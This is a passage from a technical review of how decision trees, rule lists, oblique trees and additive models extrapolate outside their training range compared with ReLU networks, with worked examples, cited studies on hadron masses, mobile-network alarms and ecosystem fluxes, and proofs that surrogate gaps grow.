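Each tree satisfies the clipping identity, so the sum does as well, and it is constant once the input has passed every threshold. But the constant can lie outside the range of the targets. Take three training points, (0, 0) with target 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) with target 1. The mean is 2/3. A one-split tree on the first feature, fitted to the errors, adds 1/3 where $x_1 = 1$ and subtracts 1/6 where $x_1 = 0$. A second tree, on the other feature, adds 1/2 where $x_2 = 1$ and subtracts 1/4 where $x_2 = 0$. At the unseen combination (1, 1) the sum is already 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/2 = 1.5, although no target exceeds 1, and with further rounds it approaches 2. (A sum of one-split trees is also an additive model.)

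Shen and Meinshausen's remark that tree ensembles never predict beyond the observed targets is therefore true of forests but not always true of boosted trees. A boosted model's predictions are still bounded, because it has finitely many trees, each with finitely many leaves.

### Rule lists and the default rule

How a rule list extrapolates depends on whether its conditions are open-ended or closed. The list for predicting reoffending that Angelino and colleagues print has both kinds. The condition "more than three priors" is open-ended, so a man with 60 prior offences meets it just as a man with four does, whatever the highest number in the data. The condition "aged 18 to 20" is closed at both ends. Suppose the youngest defendants in the data are 18. The list predicts that an 18-year-old man with no priors will reoffend, but a 17-year-old man with no priors meets none of its conditions and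 gets the default prediction that he won't.

A tree grown on the same data would treat the two men alike, because its lowest possible threshold on age is above 18. Every rule list has an equivalent decision tree, but the one for this list needs a split at the lower edge of the data, which a tree learner would never make because one side would contain no training data.

A rule's range can have closed ends only because of how the data was prepared. Angelino and colleagues' method works on categorical data, so someone must first divide age into bands. Choosing "18 to 20" or "20 and under" as the lowest band makes no difference to any training example, and it can affect fidelity on a test set only through the few test inputs outside the training range.

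When an input moves out of a closed condition, the list checks the conditions below it. The output changes from $q_k$ to the answer of the next true condition, or to the default $q_0$ if none is true. In the default case, the output jumps by $|q_k - q_0|$. A ReLU network is continuous, so its output barely changes just beyond the edge. If the surrogate matched the network at the edge, the gap between them just beyond it is therefore about the size of the jump.

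The default is also a poor guess for such inputs. Consider a list for the bank that outputs 9 for ages 50 to 60, 6 for ages 35 to 49, and 3 otherwise. The learner fitted the 3 to customers under 35, but a 61-year-old gets it too. Changing "50 to 60" to "50 or over" gives the 61-year-old a 9 without changing any output on the training data. If an analyst removes every bound that lies at the edge of the data, the clipping identity holds for the rule list as well. This is worth doing before using a rule list as a surrogate, unless there is reason to think the network's output changes at the edge.

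### Oblique splits

An oblique tree tests weighted sums of features, $w \cdot x + b \le 0$, where an ordinary tree tests one feature at a time. Each leaf stores a constant in both, but in an oblique tree, clipping an input can change which leaf it reaches. Suppose a split separates customers who earn more than $1,800 per year of age from those who earn less. A 75-year-old earning $110,000 and a 61-year-old earning $200,000 both clip to a 60-year-old earning $100,000. But the first earns $1,467 per year of age and the second $3,279, so the split sends them to different sides.

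An oblique tree's output can also jump at inputs outside the training range. Along a ray, the input crosses a split's boundary exactly where a ReLU unit with the same $w$ and $b$ would have its kink, and this point can lie far from the data. For example, a 60-year-old with an income of $100,000 crosses the boundary above when his income reaches $108,000. After the last crossing the output is constant, so the tail slope is again zero. This constant depends more finely on the ray's direction than it does for an ordinary tree. If age and income both increase without limit, an ordinary tree always ends in the same leaf, while an oblique tree can end in different leaves depending on which increases faster.

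*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) studies oblique trees with random split weights. The model draws the weights many times, sends the input down the tree each time, and averages the constants of the leaves it reaches. Averaging smooths the jumps, but the prediction stays within the range of the training targets and flattens outside the data.

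One test used the linear function $2x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3$ with a little noise. All three features lay between 0 and 1 in training and between 1.3 and 2 in the hardest test. Apart from the noise, no training target can exceed 6, while the true values in that test run from 7.8 to 12 and average 9.9. Any tree with constant leaves must therefore predict too low on every test input, by at least about 3.9 on average. A variant with a Gaussian process in each leaf, which fits a smooth curve with an uncertainty estimate, had a much smaller error against the true values.

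### A second charm quark

The clearest experiment on the clipping identity comes from particle physics. In *Extrapolation and explainability in hadron mass predictions with machine learning*, Yüksel, Bahtiyar and Soydaner (2026) trained four models to predict the masses of hadrons, which are particles made of quarks. The data contain 432 ordinary hadrons, which are either mesons (a quark and an antiquark) or baryons (three quarks). Each hadron has 15 features. Ten count the quarks and antiquarks of each type, such as the number of charm quarks. The others include charge, spin and an index that ranks particles with otherwise identical features by mass.

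The researchers made ten random splits of the data, each with 345 hadrons for training and 87 for testing. They trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 16 tanh units, two boosted-tree models (XGBoost and LightGBM), and a Gaussian process. XGBoost used 800 trees with a depth of at most 3, and LightGBM used 2,600 trees with at most seven leaves each. The researchers then applied all four models to 30 hadrons left out of both training and testing. The table gives root mean squared errors against the measured masses in MeV, a unit of particle mass.

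| Hadrons | Network | XGBoost | LightGBM | Gaussian process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, test set | 198 | 175 | 176 | 169 |
| Excited baryons with one heavy quark (10) | 331 | 307 | 341 | 733 |
| Baryons with two charm quarks (3) | 168 | about 1,180 | about 1,180 | 443 |
| Exotic candidates (17) | 283 | 977 | 1,021 | 849 |

The network was slightly worse than the other models on the ordinary test set, but on baryons with two charm quarks, the boosted trees' error was seven times the network's. No hadron in the training data has more than one charm quark or more than one bottom quark, so every split on either count separates zero from one. A baryon with two charm quarks therefore follows the same path through every tree as an otherwise identical input with one.

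In this case the clipped input does not describe a real particle. The baryon $\Xi_{cc}^{++}$ contains two charm quarks and an up quark. Clipping leaves one charm quark and one up quark, which is neither a meson nor a baryon. The trees still assign it a mass, because every input reaches some leaf, and the leaves hold values fitted to ordinary hadrons. A charm quark has a mass of roughly 1,300 MeV, so an error of 1,180 MeV is about what one would expect if the model leaves out the second charm quark.

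The trees did as well as the network on excited baryons with one heavy quark. These baryons are also new to the models, because they have larger masses than the ordinary baryons with the same quarks, but their quark counts all occur in the training data. The trees' failure is thus specific to the second charm quark.

The exotic candidates contain four or five quarks and antiquarks. For most of them, every feature is within its training range, but the combination of values doesn't appear in the training data. Clipping doesn't change these inputs, and the trees assign them to leaves fitted to ordinary hadrons that pass the same tests. The trees' errors were more than three times the network's, so boosted trees can also fail badly when every feature is within its training range.

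These errors are against measured masses, but they also set a lower limit on how far the models disagree, because the root mean squared difference between two models is at least the difference between their errors on the same inputs. For the baryons with two charm quarks, the models therefore differed by at least 1,180 − 168, or about 1,010 MeV, on average over the ten splits. The trees learned from the masses and not from the network's outputs, so they were not surrogates. But a tree surrogate fitted to the network's predictions for the same training hadrons would have the same candidate thresholds, so it too would have no split between one charm quark and two.

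The experiment is weaker evidence about ReLU networks because its network uses tanh units, which eventually level off. The network probably did well because two charm quarks are only one step beyond the data. It predicted masses of 9.3 to 9.4 GeV (1 GeV is 1,000 MeV) for the unobserved baryons with two bottom quarks, while theory gives values near 10 GeV. Yüksel and colleagues suggest that the network may respond too weakly far from the data partly because its tanh units saturate. The group of baryons with two charm quarks also has only three members, and the network's error of 168 MeV varied by 126 MeV between splits.

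### A failure that clipping does not explain

*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports a far larger failure of boosted trees and attributes it to extrapolation. The models predict four alarm settings for each cell of a mobile network, such as how many minutes a cell may stay inactive before an engineer gets an alert. They were trained on seven days of data and tested on the next three. XGBoost had an R² of −12.46 for the length of the monitoring window and −113.44 for the inactive minutes. The three neural networks had R² values between 0.59 and 0.96 for the window length and between 0.70 and 0.85 for the inactive minutes. XGBoost was the best model on the other two settings, with an R² of 0.89.

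The R² here compares predictions with target values that the researchers derived from the data by a fixed rule, so it measures accuracy, not fidelity to another model. They attribute the result to the test set including the most stressful day in the data, when a feature that sums inactive time reached 15.3, compared with a maximum of 7.5 in training. They write that such inputs fall outside all the leaves, so the trees return the nearest leaf's value and greatly overestimate the setting.

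This account has several problems. A tree's leaves cover the whole input space, so every input falls in a leaf. XGBoost outputs the same value at 15.3 as at 7.5, so the higher feature value cannot inflate its prediction. The researchers also clipped the test features to the training range before running XGBoost, which, by the clipping identity, does not change its predictions. If the correct setting changes between 7.5 and 15.3, the flat tail does cause an error, but that error is no larger than the change plus the model's error at 7.5.

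The reported errors for the inactive minutes do not fit the explanation either. If one day out of three had caused the failure, most samples would have small errors. But the mean absolute error was 143.35 minutes and the root mean squared error was 143.98 minutes, so the standard deviation of the absolute errors is only $\sqrt{143.98^2 - 143.35^2} \approx 13$ minutes. By Chebyshev's inequality, fewer than 4% of the test samples can have an error below 72 minutes.

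The R² and root mean squared error together imply that the correct settings have a standard deviation of about 13 minutes in the test data. The simplest reading is that XGBoost output roughly the same value, about 143 minutes too high, for almost every sample on all three days. For comparison, always predicting the training mean would have missed by at most 2 minutes on average. A problem that affected nearly all the test inputs in the same way would fit these numbers better than one extreme day. The cause could be a mistake in scaling a feature, or a trend feature that had moved past its training range on every later date. The paper gives no results for separate days that could settle the matter.

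The explanation may be right for the window length. The mean absolute error was 1.2 hours and the root mean squared error was 2.5 hours, so all the error could come from as few as 22% of the samples. The −12.46 may therefore be evidence of harm from extrapolation, but the much more extreme −113.44 probably has another cause.

### Natural shifts

Under the shifts that occur in many real data sets, boosted trees and ReLU networks can be about equally accurate. In Fries, Jung and colleagues (2026)'s *FLUXtrapolation*, the models predict the exchange of water and carbon between ecosystems and the atmosphere from weather and satellite data. The data are hourly measurements from 207 towers between 2015 and 2022. The researchers tested three kinds of shift:

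- In the temporal test, the models learn from the years up to 2018 and predict later years at the same towers.
- In the spatial test, they predict 40 randomly chosen towers that are missing from the training data.
- In the temperature test, they predict the 40 towers with the highest average annual temperature and learn from the others.

The table shows the hourly error for evapotranspiration, the water that evaporates from soils and plants, in hundredths of a millimetre per hour. Each value is the error at the median tower or, in the temporal test, the median tower and year.

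| Test | XGBoost | ReLU network | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | 4.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Spatial | 4.7 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| Temperature | 5.6 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

XGBoost and the network were never more than 0.2 apart, even on the warmest towers. At harder towers the differences were somewhat larger, but neither model was consistently better. In the temperature test, XGBoost had the lower 90th-percentile error for hourly values (8.4, versus 9.0 for the network), while the network had the lower one for weekly averages (4.0, versus 4.4 for XGBoost).

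The clipping identity suggests why the trees held up. Clipping matters only if a feature leaves its training range, and the randomly chosen towers have largely the same conditions as the rest. Even at a warm tower, most hours are probably no hotter than a summer afternoon somewhere in the training data. Much of the error was also unavoidable for any model. Fries and colleagues found that the relation between the inputs and evaporation differed between training and test data, because soil properties and other influences are not among the features.

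The hadron, mobile-network and ecosystem studies all measure error against the truth or a stand-in for it, but models with similar errors can make different predictions. If two models are both off by about 5 at a tower, they may agree completely, or they may differ by about 10 because one is too high and the other too low. The ecosystem results therefore show that trees can be as accurate as a network under a natural shift, but not that a tree would be a faithful surrogate there.

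In *Modeling Shipping Emissions*, Kasahara, Peters and Xu (2026) come closer to testing fidelity, although they copy an engineering formula rather than a neural network. They first trained several kinds of model on the fuel that ships reported using. When they held out the smallest or the largest quarter of dry bulk ships, the tree-based models tended to predict too much fuel for the smallest and too little for the largest. Predictions that stay constant outside the training range produce this pattern when fuel use rises with size.

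The trained models were also supposed to predict how fuel use would change if ships sailed up to 20% slower or 10% faster. In the engineering formula, engine power rises with the cube of speed, but the trees predicted almost no change in fuel use. To test whether extrapolation was the cause, Kasahara and colleagues refitted the models to fuel use calculated from the formula instead of reported fuel use, then compared their predictions with the formula's at the altered speeds.

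The trees now followed the formula much more closely, deviating mainly at the edges of the speed range. The deviation was largest for gradient boosting and much smaller for random forests and CatBoost, another boosted-tree program. Kasahara and colleagues conclude that extrapolation probably contributed to the flat response but was too weak to be the only cause.

Their measure of distance from the data supports this. They calculated the share of altered records that lay further from the centre of the data than 95% of the real ones. It was 10% when ships were 20% slower, and 5% when ships were 10% faster, the same as among the real records. Most of the altered ships still resembled real ones, so the trees seldom had to predict far outside their training range.

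## How additive models predict outside their training data

An additive surrogate's output for the bank's 75-year-old depends on how its curve for age continues past 60. Some types of curve stay level, some continue in a straight line, and others bend. Even inside the training range, an additive model cannot make the effect of one feature depend on the value of another. As a result, the outputs of some ReLU networks get further and further from those of every additive surrogate as inputs move away from the training data.

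### How each type of curve continues

Along a ray from $x_0$ in the direction $v$, an additive model outputs

$$g(x_0 + tv) = \beta_0 + \sum_j s_j(x_{0,j} + t v_j)$$

Outside the training data, an additive model still adds the value of each feature's curve, regardless of the other features. Its output for a 75-year-old is therefore its output for a 60-year-old with the same income plus $s_{\text{age}}(75) - s_{\text{age}}(60)$, and that difference is the same at every income.

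An explainable boosting machine, the additive model in the InterpretML package, builds each curve from many small trees that split on one feature. The clipping identity holds for those trees, so beyond the training data the curve keeps the value it has at the edge. A curve that assigns one value to each bin is also constant there if its outermost bins are open-ended.

A cubic spline is a curve made of cubic polynomials that join at points called knots, without jumps in height, slope or curvature. A natural cubic spline also has zero curvature at its two outermost knots. Beyond each of these, it continues in a straight line with the slope it has at that knot.

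Without that extra condition, the outermost polynomial continues past the edge of the data. Suppose the data end at age 60 and two curves for age have the same height and slope there, with a slope of 0.1 per year, but the second contains the extra term $-0.01(x - 60)^2$. Between 55 and 60 the curves differ by at most 0.25, which noise could easily hide. By age 80 the first has risen by 2 and the second has fallen by 2. A cubic term grows faster, and its magnitude is 64 times as large 20 years beyond the edge as it is 5 years inside it.

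A neural additive model fits each curve with a small network that takes a single input. If the network's units are ReLUs, the curve has straight tails, and the earlier warnings about distant kinks and undetermined slopes apply. If the units cap the ReLU at a maximum value, the curve levels off instead.

For classification, an additive model usually passes its sum through one more function. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Wei, Nair and colleagues, 2022) defines additive models in this general form. The form also makes it possible to compute exactly a model's largest deviation from some reference models. With the common logistic function, the sum is the log-odds of a class, so a curve with a sloping tail pushes the probability towards 0 or 1 as its input moves further out. The gap between two models' probabilities can never exceed 1, even where the gap between their log-odds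 grows without limit.

### A network that no additive model can copy

Take again the toy network $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, now with both features independent and uniform between 0 and 1. When features are independent, the best additive copy has a simple form, which follows from the expansion in *Additive models in high dimensions*: each curve is the network's average output at a given value of one feature, apart from a constant. For the first feature that average is

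$$\int_{1 - x_1}^{1} (x_1 + x_2 - 1)\, dx_2 = \frac{x_1^2}{2}$$

The second feature gives the same curve. The network's mean output is 1/6, and the two curves together average 1/3, so the copy must subtract 1/6:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1^2}{2} + \frac{x_2^2}{2} - \frac{1}{6}$$

The variance of the network's output is 1/18, and that of the copy's is 2/45. For a least-squares copy, the fidelity R² is the copy's variance divided by the network's, which is 0.80. The remaining fifth of the network's variance comes from the interaction between the features. The gap between the two outputs is largest at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the network outputs 0 and the copy outputs 1/3.

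The formula for $g$ holds on the unit square, and the prediction outside it depends on the type of curve. Each curve has value 0 and slope 0 at the left-hand edge and value 1/2 and slope 1 at the right-hand edge, so a linear continuation is 0 below 0 and $x - 1/2$ above 1. The table compares the linear continuation with a constant and a quadratic one for $t \ge 1$.

| Continuation | Gap at $(t, t)$, network $2t - 1$ | Gap at $(t, -t)$, network 0 | Gaps at $t = 10$ |
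|---|---|---|---|
| Level | $2t - 11/6$ | 1/3 | 18.2 and 0.3 |
| Linear | 1/6 | $t - 2/3$ | 0.2 and 9.3 |
| Quadratic | $t^2 - 2t + 5/6$ | $t^2 - 1/6$ | 80.8 and 99.8 |

All three copies match the network equally well on the square. The linear copy follows the network almost perfectly when both features rise together. When the second feature falls as the first rises, the gap between the linear copy and the network grows without limit, while the level copy stays within 1/3 of the network.

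No other choice of curves would avoid the problem. For every additive model,

$$g(t, t) + g(-t, -t) = g(t, -t) + g(-t, t)$$

because both sides add up the same four curve heights and the same constants. The network's outputs add up to $2t - 1$ on the left and 0 on the right. The gaps at the four points must therefore total at least $2t - 1$, so at least one of them is $(2t - 1)/4$ or more. The same argument at the corners of the square shows that every additive copy is off by at least 1/4 at one of them.

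### Additive copies of trained networks

Researchers had long copied neural networks into trees. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) fitted additive models to networks instead, in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*. Their main networks had two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units. They used two kinds of additive model, one with curves built from boosted trees and the other with cubic splines.

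The first test used an artificial target without interactions, with features between −1 and 1. The network had an error of 0.14 (all errors and gaps here are root mean squared). The copies differed from the network by 0.08 with trees and 0.07 with splines. The second test added three interaction terms to the target and used a newly trained network. The network's error rose to 0.21, and the gap between network and copy rose to 0.35.

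One of the added terms, $x_1 x_2$, probably explains most of that gap. For independent features between −1 and 1, this term averages zero at every value of $x_1$ and at every value of $x_2$, so the best additive copy leaves it out. Its standard deviation is 1/3, close to the gap of 0.35. The copy's curve for $x_2$ also looked the same as before, so a reader could not tell from the curves that the interaction exists.

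Tan and colleagues then copied networks trained on five real data sets. The table gives the gaps between the copies and the networks, in log-odds for the last three data sets, which are classification tasks.

| Copy | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive trees | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Additive splines | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
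| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |

On the bike data, the network's error against the true values was 0.38, so the copies were much further from the network than the network was from the truth. A smaller network with eight hidden units was easier to copy, with a gap of 0.64. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018), a later version of the work, added terms for pairs of features to the tree-based copy. The copy's error against the true bike rentals fell from 0.98 to 0.60, while on the pneumonia and credit data the pairs made almost no difference. Those figures measure accuracy rather than fidelity to the network, but they suggest some networks depend on interactions much more than others do.

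Trees and splines had nearly the same fidelity scores on every data set, so an analyst can't use those scores to choose between them. Their predictions can still differ completely outside the training data. On a day hotter than any in the data, the tree-based copy stays at its last value, while a natural spline continues to rise or fall.

An average curve can also hide variation between individuals. In the credit data, one curve rose with the number of months since a person last opened an account, although lenders expected it to fall. Tan and colleagues tested the network itself by setting this feature to the same value for every applicant, recording the predictions, and repeating this across the feature's range. The predictions rose for 70% of the applicants, so the curve summarized the average fairly but did not describe the network's response for the remaining 30%.

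### Unseen combinations

The check on the credit network combined feature values that may never occur together in real data. Additive models, trees and networks compute their outputs for such inputs very differently, even if they all match on the data.

Suppose the network and the two small trees described earlier agree on all of the bank's customers. They output 2 for customers under 25, 5 for older customers who earn up to $40,000, and 8 for older customers who earn more. None of the bank's customers is under 25 and earns more than $40,000. For a 22-year-old who earns $95,000, one tree outputs 8 and the other outputs 2. A forest that contains both kinds of tree averages their outputs.

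In the additive surrogate, a high income adds 3, an effect fitted from the older customers, and being under 25 subtracts 3, an effect fitted from the low earners. Its output for the rich 22-year-old is therefore 5 + 3 − 3 = 5. If the network's output for older low earners were 3 instead of 5, the additive surrogate would output 2 + 8 − 3 = 7 for this customer, because it uses all three groups. The trees would still output 8 or 2, because each uses only one group.

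A ReLU network applies the affine function of the input's linear region, which may lie entirely in the empty corner. Consider a hidden unit that computes

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{income} - 40}{60} - \frac{\text{age} - 20}{5}\right)$$

with income in thousands of dollars. It outputs 0 for every customer in the data and about 0.52 for the rich 22-year-old. Changing its output weight from −10 to 10 would raise the network's output for that person by about 10 and leave all the outputs on the data unchanged.

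### When adding the curves is provably right

If the network is itself additive, adding the curves can give the correct output for combinations that never occur in the data. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, worked out conditions for this. They ask how much two additive models that nearly agree on a training distribution $P$ can disagree on a new distribution $Q$, and measure it by the largest possible ratio of mean squared differences:

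$$\tau = \sup_{g,\,h\ \text{additive}} \frac{E_Q[(g(x) - h(x))^2]}{E_P[(g(x) - h(x))^2]}$$

For two features with finitely many values, the answer depends on a graph. Draw a point for each value of each feature, and connect two points if their values occur together in the data. If the graph is connected, and $Q$ contains no value that is missing from $P$, then $\tau$ is finite. Their theorem gives the bound

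$$\tau \le \frac{2}{\lambda_2} \max_{i,\,t} \frac{Q(x_i = t)}{P(x_i = t)}$$

where $\lambda_2$, the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the graph, is small if the graph nearly splits into separate clusters.

The bank's three groups make a connected graph in which "under 25" connects to "low income", "low income" to "25 or over", and "25 or over" to "high income". If the three groups are equally common in the training data and all four groups are equally common in the new data, $\lambda_2$ is 1/2 and the bound is 6, while the true value of $\tau$ is 3. Two additive models that differ by at most 0.1 on each of the three groups differ by at most 0.3 on the fourth.

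Without the older low earners, the graph would split in two. We could then add any number to an additive model's value for "under 25" and subtract the same number from its value for "low income" without changing its outputs on the data. Its output for the rich 22-year-old, however, would change by that number. So the data may not determine the model's output for a new combination of feature values, even if each value occurs in the data.

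Relatively few examples can connect the graph. According to *Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024), if the data contain random combinations of $m$ features with $d$ values each, on the order of $md + d \log d$ examples determine an additive function on all $d^m$ combinations. For ten features with ten values each, this is about 120 examples, times an unspecified constant, compared with ten billion combinations. The result assumes outputs without noise, which suits a surrogate because the network it imitates always gives the same output for the same input.

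Dong and Ma also show that, for continuous features, $\tau$ is finite for every $Q$ that preserves the distribution of each single feature, provided that every pair of features has a joint Gaussian distribution and no feature is an exact linear combination of the others. For two features with correlation $\rho$, $\tau$ is at most $2/(1 - |\rho|)$, so the mean squared difference can grow up to 20-fold at a correlation of 0.9 and up to 200-fold at 0.99.

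These guarantees compare one additive model with another, and most trained networks are not additive. Dong and Ma cover such cases with a second result. Write $f$ for the network, $g$ for the surrogate and $\varepsilon$ for the mean squared gap between the network and some additive model, averaged over $P$ and $Q$. Then

$$E_Q[(f - g)^2] \le (8\tau + 4)\,\varepsilon + 4\tau\, E_P[(f - g)^2]$$

A better fit on $P$ shrinks only the second term. The first remains as long as the network contains interactions.

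The network $\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ shows the effect. Its features were independent in training, which is ideal for learning the curves, and $\tau$ is at most 2. Suppose that in the new data $x_2$ always equals $1 - x_1$. Each feature is still uniform between 0 and 1, but the network now outputs 0 for every input, while the copy's outputs range from 1/12 to 1/3. The mean squared gap triples, from 1/90 to 1/30. If this copy is used as the additive model that defines $\varepsilon$, the bound is 0.53, which is about 16 times the actual value and larger than the squared gap at any point in the unit square. The result explains where the disagreement comes from, but it would not help much in predicting its size here.

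*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* describes a way to learn interactions from data in which only one feature at a time is active, such as tests of single drugs. The method relies on how noise in the outcomes changes with the dose, and assumes the noise enters before a nonlinear function. A surrogate trained on a network's outputs cannot benefit from this, because those outputs contain no noise.

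### Correlated features

When features are strongly correlated, an additive surrogate can have a very high fidelity score even though its curves are almost arbitrary. In the extreme case, the two features of the example network are always equal in the data. The network's output there is $\max(0,\ 2x - 1)$, where $x$ is their shared value, and any two curves that add up to this function match the network exactly on the data. For example, the surrogate could split the effect equally between the features or assign all of it to the first.

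A partial dependence copy does not require this choice. Each of its curves comes from setting one feature to a fixed value in every row of the data, averaging the network's outputs, and repeating this for other values. Here the curves are again $x_1^2/2$ and $x_2^2/2$, because the altered rows cover the whole square. The table shows R² against the network for the three copies, with the last copy's constant set to −1/6.

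| Copy | R² on the data ($x_1 = x_2$) | R² on the whole square |
|---|---|---|
| Effect split equally | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| Effect all on $x_1$ | 1.00 | −0.31 |
| Partial dependence | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Two copies with perfect fidelity on the data can differ greatly on unseen combinations, and one of them does worse there than always predicting the mean. The partial dependence copy is somewhat less faithful on the data but matches better elsewhere. This trade-off may partly explain its large gaps on the loan and Magic data, but those gaps alone don't show that it did better on unseen combinations.

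Tan and colleagues found this sharing of effects in a real data set on bike rentals, where temperature and "feels like" temperature have a correlation of 0.988. They doubled the number of rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18 degrees, left the "feels like" temperature unchanged, and retrained the network. The additive copy then had a bump in the curves for both features. The two bumps add up correctly on an ordinary day, but if only one temperature fell in the affected range, the copy would apply only part of the increase.

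*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) compares linear regression, random forests and neural networks on correlated data. It measures each feature's importance by shuffling its values between rows and recording how much the prediction error grows. Shuffling one of two correlated features creates combinations of values not seen in training, so this measure depends partly on how each model extrapolates.

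In the main simulation, the target was a weighted sum of ten features with a little noise. Features 1 to 5 had the same weight, and feature 9 had a weight 20% higher. When all the features were independent, forests, networks and linear regression ranked them alike. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked those two above features 3 to 5, and often above feature 9. Linear regression kept the correct order. Its predicted change when $x_1$ moves is the same at every value of $x_2$, including in the unfamiliar combinations that shuffling creates. Linear regression also had an advantage because the true function was linear.

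A smaller simulation showed how the other models went wrong. The target depended only on $x_1$, and the two features again had a correlation of 0.9. In the empty corner where $x_1$ is large and $x_2$ is small, some trees took their output from data with large values of both features and others from data with small values of both. The forest averaged the two, so its output wrongly depended on $x_2$. The networks were closer to the truth on average but varied widely between training runs. Hooker and Mentch measured errors against the truth. They built the networks with R's nnet package, which uses sigmoid units instead of ReLUs.

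*Please Stop Permuting Features* recommends retraining the model without the feature, or drawing the feature's new values from its distribution conditional on the other features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) argues that the problem extends to many newer measures, including SHAP values, and proposes moving each value only a limited distance within its distribution. Unrestricted measures can also rank features differently for a surrogate and its network because the two models disagree on unseen combinations of feature values, even if they agree on all the real data.

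## Why the gap between surrogate and network grows

Far enough along any ray, a ReLU network is linear and a tree is constant. If the network's slope there is not zero, the gap between them grows without bound, even if the tree fits the network closely inside the training range.

### The proof

Along the ray $x_0 + tv$, the network outputs $at + b$ beyond its last kink, where $a$ is the tail slope derived earlier and $b$ is the line's intercept at $t = 0$. A tree or rule list outputs a constant $c$ once the ray has crossed all the thresholds it will ever cross. For tree ensembles, $c$ is the average of the trees' constants in a forest and their sum in a boosted model.

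Once both models have settled, the gap is

$$|at + b - c|$$

If $a = 0$, the gap stays at $|b - c|$ forever. If $a \neq 0$, the triangle inequality gives

$$|at + b - c| \ \ge\ |a|\,t - |b - c|$$

so the gap exceeds any number $M$ once $t > (M + |b - c|)/|a|$. The gap therefore grows without limit exactly when the tail slope is not zero.

The second half of the proof works for any surrogate with bounded outputs, including an additive model whose curves all level off. If the outputs always lie between $-B$ and $B$, the gap is at least $|a|t - |b| - B$.

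A surrogate with linear tails eventually outputs $a't + b'$, and the gap becomes

$$|(a - a')\,t + (b - b')|$$

The gap between the network, with slope $a$, and the surrogate, with slope $a'$, grows by $|a - a'|$ per unit of $t$ and stays constant only if the two slopes are equal. For a tree, $a' = 0$.

The slope of the infinitely wide networks in Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues converges to a constant $\beta_v$, although the networks never become exactly straight. If $\beta_v$ is not zero, the slope eventually stays within $|\beta_v|/2$ of $\beta_v$. The network's output then changes by at least $|\beta_v|/2$ per unit of distance, so its gap from any constant still grows without limit.

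### A worked example

Consider a network with one feature and two hidden units,

$$f(x) = 2\max(0,\ x) - \max(0,\ x - 1)$$

and a training range from 0 to 2. The network outputs 0 for negative $x$, $2x$ between 0 and 1, and $x + 1$ from there on. The surrogate is a tree with eight leaves of width 0.25, each of which outputs the network's average over that leaf. In the last leaf, from 1.75 to 2, the network rises from 2.75 to 3, so the leaf outputs 2.875.

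Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the training range. In a leaf where the network has slope $s$, the mean squared gap is $s^2 \times 0.25^2 / 12$. This is 0.0208 for the four leaves on the left and 0.0052 for the four on the right, or 0.0130 on average. The variance of the network's output is 0.771, so the fidelity is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{0.0130}{0.771} = 0.983$$

To the right of the training range, the gap is $x + 1 - 2.875 = x - 1.875$, which exceeds 5 once $x$ passes 6.875. To the left of 0, both units are inactive and the network is flat. The first leaf outputs 0.25 there, so the gap is 0.25 at both $x = -1$ and $x = -1{,}000$.

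The linear surrogate fitted by least squares to the network's outputs on the training range is $1.5x + 0.25$, with a fidelity of 0.973. Its slope differs from the network's by 0.5 on the right and by 1.5 on the left.

| $x$ | Network | Tree | Gap of the tree | Line | Gap of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −11.75 | 11.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.875 | 1.125 | 4.75 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 11 | 2.875 | 8.125 | 15.25 | 4.25 |

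The two surrogates have almost the same fidelity inside the training range. Outside it, the better choice depends on the direction.

Fidelity can also be computed on inputs outside the training range. Between 2 and 4, the network's output has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1/3. The tree's mean squared gap is $1/3 + (4 - 2.875)^2 = 1.60$, so R² is $1 - 1.60/0.333$, or about −3.8. R² has no lower limit, as Eshbaugh notes. A negative value means the tree matches the network less closely than a constant equal to the network's mean on those inputs. Here that constant is 4, a value the network never reaches in the training range.

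However, R² is a poor measure of how the gap grows. Extending the test interval from [2, 4] to [2, 10] raises the root mean squared gap from 1.26 to 4.73, yet R² improves from −3.8 to −3.2. R² divides the mean squared gap by the variance of the network's output, which grows with the length of the interval. Tests of a surrogate far from its training data should therefore report the gap as well as R².

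The gap becomes large for trained networks too. The GELU network that Rocha and colleagues trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3 outputs about 1,100 at $x = 200$ and 1,180 at $x = -200$. GELU networks only approach straight lines, but the difference is negligible at that distance. Within the training range, the network's output reaches only about 9. A tree surrogate that averages outputs from that range cannot exceed this value, so it would be more than 1,000 below the network at both points.

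### Why a better fit inside the range does not help

Adding leaves quickly improves the tree's fidelity inside the training range. With $n$ equal leaves, where $n$ is even, R² is $1 - 40/(37n^2)$ on the training range and $-3(1 + 1/n)^2$ between 2 and 4.

| Leaves | R² from 0 to 2 | Output of the last leaf | Gap at $x = 10$ | R² from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.983 | 2.875 | 8.125 | −3.80 |
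| 16 | 0.996 | 2.938 | 8.063 | −3.39 |
| 64 | 0.9997 | 2.984 | 8.016 | −3.09 |
| Infinitely many | 1 | 3 | 8 | −3 |

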